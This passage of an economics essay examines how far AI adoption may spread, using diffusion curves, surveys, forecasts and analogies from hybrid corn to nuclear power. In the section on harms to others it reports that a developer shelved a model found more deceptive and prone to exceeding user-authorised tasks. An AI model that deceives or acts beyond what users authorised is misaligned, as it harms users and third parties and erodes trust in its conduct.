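School bans are closer to the collective choice that many parents in the experiment wanted. Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest school districts in the United States had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. The bans came after use had already spread. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed American school principals and found that students used AI mostly for homework and writing, and that policies, guidance and teacher training had lagged behind AI use.

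A school ban is hard to enforce outside school, where students do homework. A parent who thinks her daughter's classmates are using AI at home may still pay for a subscription so that her daughter doesn't fall behind. Adults often ignore such rules too, for example by using forbidden tools at work. Researchers could measure the effect of New York's ban by comparing eighth graders, whom it covers, with ninth graders, whom it doesn't. If use fell sharply among eighth graders, at home as well as at school, that would suggest many had been using AI mainly to keep up.

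Local votes on data centres restrict the supply of AI. Political Wire reported that on November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution, which would concern them just as much if the data centres weren't used for AI. A resident can vote against a local data centre and still use a chatbot without contradiction, because the chatbot can run on computers in another county.

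| Action | What it limits | How people can still use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott of ChatGPT | One company's sales | With another company's chatbot |
| School ban | Use in one place | At home |
| Vote against a data centre | Where companies can add capacity | Through data centres elsewhere |

Boycotting AI and refusing to host data centres also affect other users differently. While companies are short of computing capacity, they can sell what a boycotter gives up to another customer, so total use may not fall. If enough places refuse data centres, prices will rise or usage limits will tighten, even for people who have no objection to AI. Slower growth in adoption would then look like weak demand, although local opposition to data centres would have caused it.

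Politics may become a stronger limit on AI adoption than individual choice, because users who can't slow AI down by cancelling a subscription can still vote. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Since about half of adults use chatbots, at least one adult in six must both use them and think AI is moving too fast.

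### Harms that fall on others

Users' caution protects other people only incidentally. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $3 per user each month, save the user $1 in expected losses, and save strangers $6, for instance by making the product less useful to scammers. The safeguard is worth $7 in total, but the user would pay only $1 for it, so a developer that cares only about sales would leave it out. If the law made the developer pay for more than a third of the harm to strangers, adding the safeguard would be cheaper than leaving it out.

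Publishers, for example, lose readers and advertising income when search engines show AI summaries, while users hardly notice whether the summaries are there. Agarwal and Sen found that people clicked through to other websites 38 percent less often when a summary appeared. In a later ProMarket article, they put the fall at 39.8 percent. Summaries appeared for about 42 percent of searches, so the original results imply that clicks fell by about 15 percent overall.

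Part of the publishers' loss is ordinary competition, because a reader who gets a correct answer sooner benefits. But Google's summaries draw on the publishers' work, so if publishers respond by producing less, future summaries will have less material and users will eventually lose too. No single user can prevent that by clicking on more links.

Users may prefer products that protect others less. People in Zou's privacy survey would pay most to stop humans from reviewing their conversations, although such reviews can catch someone planning a fraud. A user who wants help with a scam would prefer a chatbot with no safeguards.

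Developers have other reasons to be careful, including reputation and liability. The QuitGPT campaign shows that some customers will leave over conduct that doesn't affect them personally. But reputation offers weak protection when nobody can trace a harm to a particular product. Liability can apply to harms that customers don't care about, but only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the developer can afford to pay.

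Business customers may have the most influence, because some spend thousands of dollars per employee and bear the loss when an agent deletes files or misleads a client. But they too have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers unless the law makes them responsible. A developer that delays a model out of caution also risks losing subscribers to a rival that doesn't.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

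OpenAI's decision can be read as giving up sales to protect the public, but a company that cared only about profit might have done the same to avoid refunds, lawsuits and lost business contracts. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions could harm people who never chose to use it. Customers would also dislike those faults, especially if they had given an OpenAI agent access to their email and bank cards. The decision left OpenAI without a planned product in a competitive market, but the sacrifice was limited because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

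The two motives would lead to different decisions about a model that served its users perfectly but put other people at risk, such as one that reliably helped anyone who asked to break into a stranger's computer. Customers would have little reason to complain about it, so a developer's decision to withhold it without legal pressure or a threat to its reputation would be much better evidence of concern for the public.

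## Where will demand for AI level off?

Adoption figures can't yet show where AI use will level off. A curve that ends at 65 percent of working-age Americans and one that ends at 90 percent both fit the surveys so far. Fears about earlier products, such as online shopping and Facebook, kept few people away for long. When perceived risk did restrict a technology, retailers, regulators and voters made most of the decisions, as with genetically modified food and nuclear power. AI use may also level off at several points, because people choose separately whether to try it, use it daily, pay for it and let it act for them.

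### The S-shaped curve and hybrid corn

Many products spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. Economists often describe this pattern with a logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of people using the product at time t, K is the adoption ceiling, r is the speed of adoption, and t0 is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling. Adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, or nearly nine years if r is 0.5 per year.

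In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted this curve to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts. Hybrid seed comes from crossing selected strains of corn. His estimates for four states show how much the results varied.

| State | Year use reached 10% of its ceiling | Speed (r) | Ceiling, as a share of corn acreage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 65% |
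| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% |

Profit explained much of the variation in how fast farmers adopted hybrid corn and the level at which adoption stopped rising. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more than older varieties almost everywhere, according to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960). A 20 percent gain adds 10 bushels an acre on land that used to yield 50, but only 4 on land that used to yield 20. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more from switching. Together, the size of the gain and the acreage per farm accounted for roughly two-thirds of the differences in adoption speed.

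The same two measures explained a good part of the differences in ceilings. In western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, use had leveled off at 30 to 60 percent of the acreage by 1959, because hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. That could explain the low ceilings even if farmers there trusted the seed. Georgia started late because seed producers had no good hybrids for the South until the mid-1940s.

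The speed and ceiling of AI adoption may vary by occupation, as those of hybrid corn varied by region. Equitable Growth reports that 87.3 percent of computer and information research scientists use AI at work, compared with 5.3 percent of animal caretakers. A national figure combines many such groups, so it could keep rising for years after use among programmers has levelled off.

Profit may not fully explain the spread of hybrid corn. In *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, Sutch points to the droughts of 1934 and 1936 and to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, had founded the best-known hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Sutch attributes the later acceleration to better varieties. A logistic curve can fit the data well under either account, so a good fit doesn't show why farmers adopted hybrid corn.

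The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of household goods such as clothes dryers, separates two reasons for adopting:

dA/dt = (p + qA/K)(K − A)

The left side is the rate at which new users join, and K − A is the share of people who will join but haven't yet. The number p measures outside influences such as advertising, and q measures imitation, whose effect grows as more people use the product. If p is zero, the curve is logistic, with r equal to q.

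Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve without imitation, though. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, criticises models in which people adopt late only because they have not heard about a product from someone who uses it. Well-informed people can also have good reasons to wait. An innovation with a fixed cost, for example, may not pay on a small farm until it becomes cheaper or better.

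Most Americans already know about chatbots. If those who don't use them are waiting until AI is worth the trouble, where demand levels off depends on how much the products improve.

### Why the surveys cannot fix the ceiling

The share of Americans aged 18 to 64 using generative AI rose from about 45 percent in August 2024 to 56 percent in November 2025. A logistic curve with any ceiling above 56 percent can pass through those two points. The growth rate r is about 0.81 a year if the ceiling is 65 percent and about 0.40 if it is 90 percent. The table compares these two curves with survey results from Bick and colleagues and, for August 2026, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey.

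| | Aug 2024 | Nov 2025 | May 2026 | Aug 2026 | Nov 2026 | Nov 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with K = 65% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% | 63.0% |
| Curve with K = 90% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 60.1% | 62.1% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Survey | 44.6% | 55.9% | 61.8% | 60.8% | – | – |

The two curves' ceilings differ by 25 points, but their predictions for November 2026 differ by only about three. The May survey result was above both curves, and the August result was between them, slightly closer to the lower one. Chance alone can move a result by a point or two, so neither result is enough to choose between the curves. By November 2027, the curves will be almost eight points apart, which should be enough to tell which is right, if either is.

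Both curves are probably wrong, however. Extended backwards, they imply that 23 to 30 percent of working-age adults were already using generative AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but almost nobody was. Use must have grown much faster at first than either curve allows, and more slowly since.

Assuming that adoption started from zero in November 2022 fits the history better, but it still doesn't determine where adoption will level off. In one possible scenario, 35 percent of adults will never use AI, and half of the eventual users who haven't yet started do so each year. In another, only 10 percent will never use it, a quarter of adults started immediately, and a fifth of the remaining eventual users start each year.

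| | Aug 2024 | Nov 2025 | Aug 2026 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who will ever join does so at the same rate | 46% | 57% | 60% | 65% |
| Some join at once and the rest slowly | 46% | 57% | 62% | 90% |
| Survey | 45% | 56% | 61% | Unknown |

The first story is a Bass model without imitation. In the second, growth slows early because the most eager people have already joined. A forecaster could easily mistake that slowdown for a sign that adoption is near its limit.

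The August survey contains one possible sign of a plateau. Overall use fell for the first time since the series began, though by only a percentage point. Use at work fell from 45.2 to 40.5 percent of employed adults, which is more than chance would normally produce, and the share of work hours in which people used AI fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent. Summer holidays probably don't explain the fall, because use at work rose between the same months a year earlier. But the share of American firms using AI kept rising into the autumn, so the fall may come from an unusual group of respondents. A second fall in the next survey would be much stronger evidence of a plateau.

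People's reasons for not using AI give a rough idea of how far the ceiling on adoption could move. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) reports a survey from the turn of the year in which 64 percent of American adults used AI at least monthly. Among non-users, 48 percent had not found a use for it, 37 percent did not trust it, 26 percent had privacy concerns and 3 percent mentioned cost. Those who distrusted AI were 8 to 14 percent of all adults, depending on whether people who used it less than once a month counted as non-users. If all of them started using AI monthly, the share of adults who do so would still be below 80 percent.

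Verasight also estimates that AI spread about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as cell phones. Some of that difference is because a television was expensive, while a chatbot is free on a phone that people already own. Early speed is also a poor guide to how many people will eventually adopt a product. Cell phones spread more slowly than AI, and nearly every American adult now has one.

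### Technologies that people feared but used

Surveys of people who stayed off the internet show the same mix of reasons as surveys about AI. In 2013, Pew found that 15 percent of American adults did not use the internet. About a third of them said it wasn't relevant to them, another third found it difficult to use, and 19 percent mentioned the cost. Only about 3 percent gave worries about privacy, viruses or hackers as their main reason. In a 2021 survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, 58 percent of offline households said they had no need for or interest in the internet, while 18 percent could not afford it.

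Many people who said they didn't need the internet later changed their minds. In September 2018, Pew reported that the share of adults using the internet had barely changed in two years, levelling off at about nine in ten. By early 2021 it had risen to 93 percent, after the pandemic moved much of daily life online and made it harder to do without a connection. Demand can therefore level off for years and still rise again when a product becomes more useful or the alternatives get worse.

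Online shopping is a better test of whether fear limits adoption, because early shoppers were asked to type their card numbers into unfamiliar websites. In a 2007 Pew survey, 75 percent of American internet users disliked giving out card numbers or personal information online, but 66 percent had bought something online. At least 41 percent had therefore shopped online despite disliking this. Pew estimated that the share who had shopped online would have been 73 percent if the worried users had felt safe.

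By that estimate, fear deterred about a fifth of the internet users who had never bought anything online. It may also have reduced how much other users bought. American law limited cardholders' losses, so banks and shops bore most of the risk and had good reason to reduce it. Online sales grew from less than 1 percent of American retail sales at the end of 1999 to about 16 percent in 2024.

When a feared harm becomes public, some users may leave a product or use it less. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data without their permission, and Facebook later said up to 87 million people might be affected. In a Pew survey a few months later, 26 percent of American users said they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year, and 42 percent said they had taken a break of several weeks or more.

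Even so, Facebook had 184 million daily users in the US and Canada at the end of 2017 and 186 million a year later. Some people probably used Facebook less without leaving, and others may have returned after a break. The market was also nearly saturated before the scandal, and the scandal could have prevented some growth even though the number of users stayed flat.

That autumn, half a year after the scandal, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues measured how much users still valued Facebook. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they asked 2,743 American users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The economists then randomly chose some of those who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

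The people paid to go without Facebook for a month gained about an hour a day and became slightly happier, though they knew less about the news. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were using Facebook 23 percent less than the comparison group. A similar drop is hard to see in Facebook's user numbers after the scandal. Part of the demand for Facebook was evidently habit, which can keep use high even if people would be content with less.

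The median AI user wanted about $11 to give up AI for a month in March 2026, a ninth of the Facebook figure. The comparison is imperfect because the Facebook study used real payments and recruited fairly active users. But it suggests that a typical AI user would have less to lose by quitting after a scandal than a typical Facebook user did. Heavy users of AI, who account for nearly all its value, would be much harder to drive away.

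### When perceived risk did restrict uptake

British shoppers willingly bought genetically modified (GM) food before Europeans came to reject it. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée that was cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans over the next few years. Sales fell after a scientist said on television in August 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and both chains had withdrawn the purée by the end of 1999.

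Supermarkets then removed GM ingredients from their own brands, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2015, more than half of its member states chose to ban the cultivation of GM crops. By then, shoppers happy to buy a cheap GM product could seldom find one. Retailers were partly responding to customers, but objections from a minority could be enough. If a tenth of shoppers would go elsewhere to avoid GM ingredients and the rest barely cared, it was safer for a supermarket to remove the ingredients.

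In the United States, by contrast, genetically modified (GM) varieties now cover more than 90 percent of corn, soybean and cotton acreage. Yet in a 2018 Pew survey, 49 percent of American adults thought that foods with GM ingredients were worse for their health than other foods. These ingredients were in many ordinary products, usually without a label, and avoiding them took effort. Levels of use therefore differed widely between places with similar worries, depending on what shops and governments did.

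Individual users had even less say over nuclear power, since a household can't choose which power station supplies its electricity. Austria had already built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, when 50.5 percent of voters opposed starting it in a November 1978 referendum, and it never opened. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from 17 reactors in 2010, but decided to close them all after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The last three shut down in April 2023. Neighboring France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

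In the United States, cost probably limited nuclear power at least as much as fear did. In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors to be operating by 2000, but only a little over 100 were. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The accident led to stricter rules, which raised costs further. Perceived risk can therefore restrict a technology by making it more expensive, even if customers never refuse it.

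AI resembles online shopping in uses that individuals can choose for themselves, and nuclear power in uses that need others' approval. A person can try a chatbot privately and stop whenever she likes, so she is unlikely to be kept away even if retailers or voters generally reject it. Robotaxis and data centres need permits, so people who will never use them can still block them. Schools and hospitals also decide as institutions whether to use AI. In these cases, the views of an organised minority may matter more than the average user's tolerance of costs and risks.

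These examples are a biased sample because they are all famous, either for being widely adopted, like the internet and Facebook, or for being controversial, like GM food and nuclear power. If users quietly abandoned a product because it seemed unsafe, there would be few surveys about it and economists would have little reason to study it. The examples therefore show that a technology can spread despite widespread fear, but not how often this happens. Researchers could estimate how often by following every consumer product launched in a given year, including the failures.

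### More than one plateau

A logistic curve has a fixed ceiling, but the ceiling for hybrid corn rose. Griliches expected it to change as hybrids and corn markets improved, and American farmers now use hybrid seed for nearly all their corn, including in states where use had once seemed to level off well below that. In *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (1998), Griliches wrote that he had never been entirely happy with a curve driven only by time. His thesis had explored an alternative in which better seed and lower prices drove adoption.

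That alternative suits AI better because the product is changing so fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the typical user's valuation of AI more than tripled between July 2025 and March 2026. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024 and gave up used a much weaker product than the ones on sale now. Improvements don't benefit everyone equally, though. A model that can work alone for a day is worth a lot to a programmer but may be worth no more than a weaker one to someone who wants recipes.

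Different kinds of use can also level off at different times. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports a survey for a technology industry group. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (Edelman) gives results from polls by the research organisation Epoch AI and Ipsos. *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (yegg, 2026) compares two years of Gallup survey results for Generation Z.

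| Kind of use | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| American adults who have ever used generative AI (Wham) | 45%, two years earlier | 75%, published Nov 2026 |
| Americans aged 18–64 who use it now (Harvard University) | 61.8%, May 2026 | 60.8%, Aug 2026 |
| Generation Z who use AI at least rarely (yegg) | 79%, 2025 | 81%, 2026 |
| American adults who use AI at least six days a week (Edelman) | 8%, Mar 2026 | 19%, Aug 2026 |

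The share of young people who use AI at least occasionally may already be close to its ceiling, at around 80 percent. They have heard more about AI than other age groups, so lack of awareness can't explain why a fifth of them never use it. Near-daily use more than doubled in five months among adults of all ages. A rise that fast needs confirmation from other surveys, but it fits a pattern in which existing users use AI more while few new people start.

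The 75 percent figure includes people who tried AI once and stopped, so current use could still have a ceiling of 65 percent, the lower of the two in the earlier example. Current use falls whenever more people stop using AI than start, even though the share who have ever used it can hardly fall. A company's active users could decline in the same month that the number of people who have tried its product reaches a record.

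About 3 percent of American consumers pay for AI, so paid use has much more room to grow, but it may stay low as long as free versions satisfy most users. A better free version could increase the share of people who eventually use AI daily while reducing the share who would ever pay for it.

Delegation to AI agents is at an even earlier stage. The number of people who let AI spend their money or send their messages could grow for years after the number of chatbot users stops rising. It could also level off at a much lower number, because a small chance of a large loss matters more when an agent acts alone. A logistic curve for chatbot use is therefore no guide to demand for agents, even though many of the same people will use both.

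Social pressure could make AI use settle at either a low or a high level, if AI becomes more valuable to each person as classmates and colleagues adopt it. Suppose 40 percent of workers would use AI whatever others did, and another 40 percent would use it only if more than half of their colleagues did. Use would stop at 40 percent. But if a new employer rule led 11 percent of workers, all from the second group, to start using AI, the rest of that group would follow. Use would rise to about 80 percent without any change in the product or in what people thought of its risks.

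### Forecasts of AI demand

Published forecasts disagree partly because they predict different things. In 2025, OpenAI, the bank HSBC, the research firm Gartner, the consultancy Bain and the International Energy Agency (IEA) made forecasts that depend on future AI use. OpenAI's comes from internal projections reported by The Information.

| Who | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.6 billion weekly ChatGPT users by 2030, of whom 220 million pay | The share who pay rises from about 5% to 8.5% |
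| HSBC | 3 billion regular ChatGPT users by 2030, or 44% of the world's adults | About a tenth of users pay |
| Gartner | $1.5 trillion of spending on AI in 2025 and $2 trillion in 2026 | Includes servers, and phones and computers with AI built in |
| Bain | AI companies will need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 and fall $800 billion short | Demand for computing power keeps growing rapidly |
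| IEA | Data centres will use between 700 and 1,700 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035 | AI adoption is slow in the lowest case and fast in the highest |

OpenAI and HSBC predict similar numbers of users, and both predictions are ambitious. ChatGPT had one billion monthly users in June 2026, so it would have to add at least 1.6 billion in about four years to meet OpenAI's projection. Many of the new users would have to live in countries where $20 a month is a large part of a typical income. Even if OpenAI reached its projected number of users, its revenue could fall far short of the forecast. If the share who pay stayed at 5 percent, it would have 130 million subscribers in 2030, 90 million fewer than it projected.

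Gartner's estimates of AI spending vary widely depending on what they count. In July 2025, the firm forecast that about $14 billion would be spent that year on generative AI models themselves, the figure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used for worldwide revenue. Its broader total, published two months later, was about a hundred times as large and included nearly $300 billion for smartphones that can run generative AI. Replacing a broken phone with one of these adds hundreds of dollars to that total, even if the buyer never uses the AI.

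Bain calculates how much revenue would pay for the computing power it expects companies to build. Its $2 trillion figure is therefore the revenue needed, not a prediction of what customers will spend. The predicted shortfall could disappear if businesses hand over more work to agents or if computing becomes cheaper. The shortfall could also lead companies to build less, and then the high demand in the forecast would never appear.

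Of the five, the IEA is the most open about uncertainty. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 for all kinds of computing, including AI. In the IEA's slowest case, AI spreads less than expected, shortages delay construction, and electricity use levels off at around 700 terawatt-hours. In its fastest case, electricity use reaches more than twice that. Even these figures don't separate demand for AI from its efficiency, because more efficient chips could hold electricity use steady while people use far more AI.

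Forecasts for the next few months have been more reliable, because most of the users they count have already made up their minds. American firms' six-month forecasts of their own AI use have usually been close to the outcome, but the firms only needed to know their own plans. A forecast for 2030 depends on products that don't exist yet and on people who have so far found no reason to use AI. The Real-Time Population Survey's economists expect use at work to deepen as people gain experience, according to Equitable Growth, but they don't say where it will level off.
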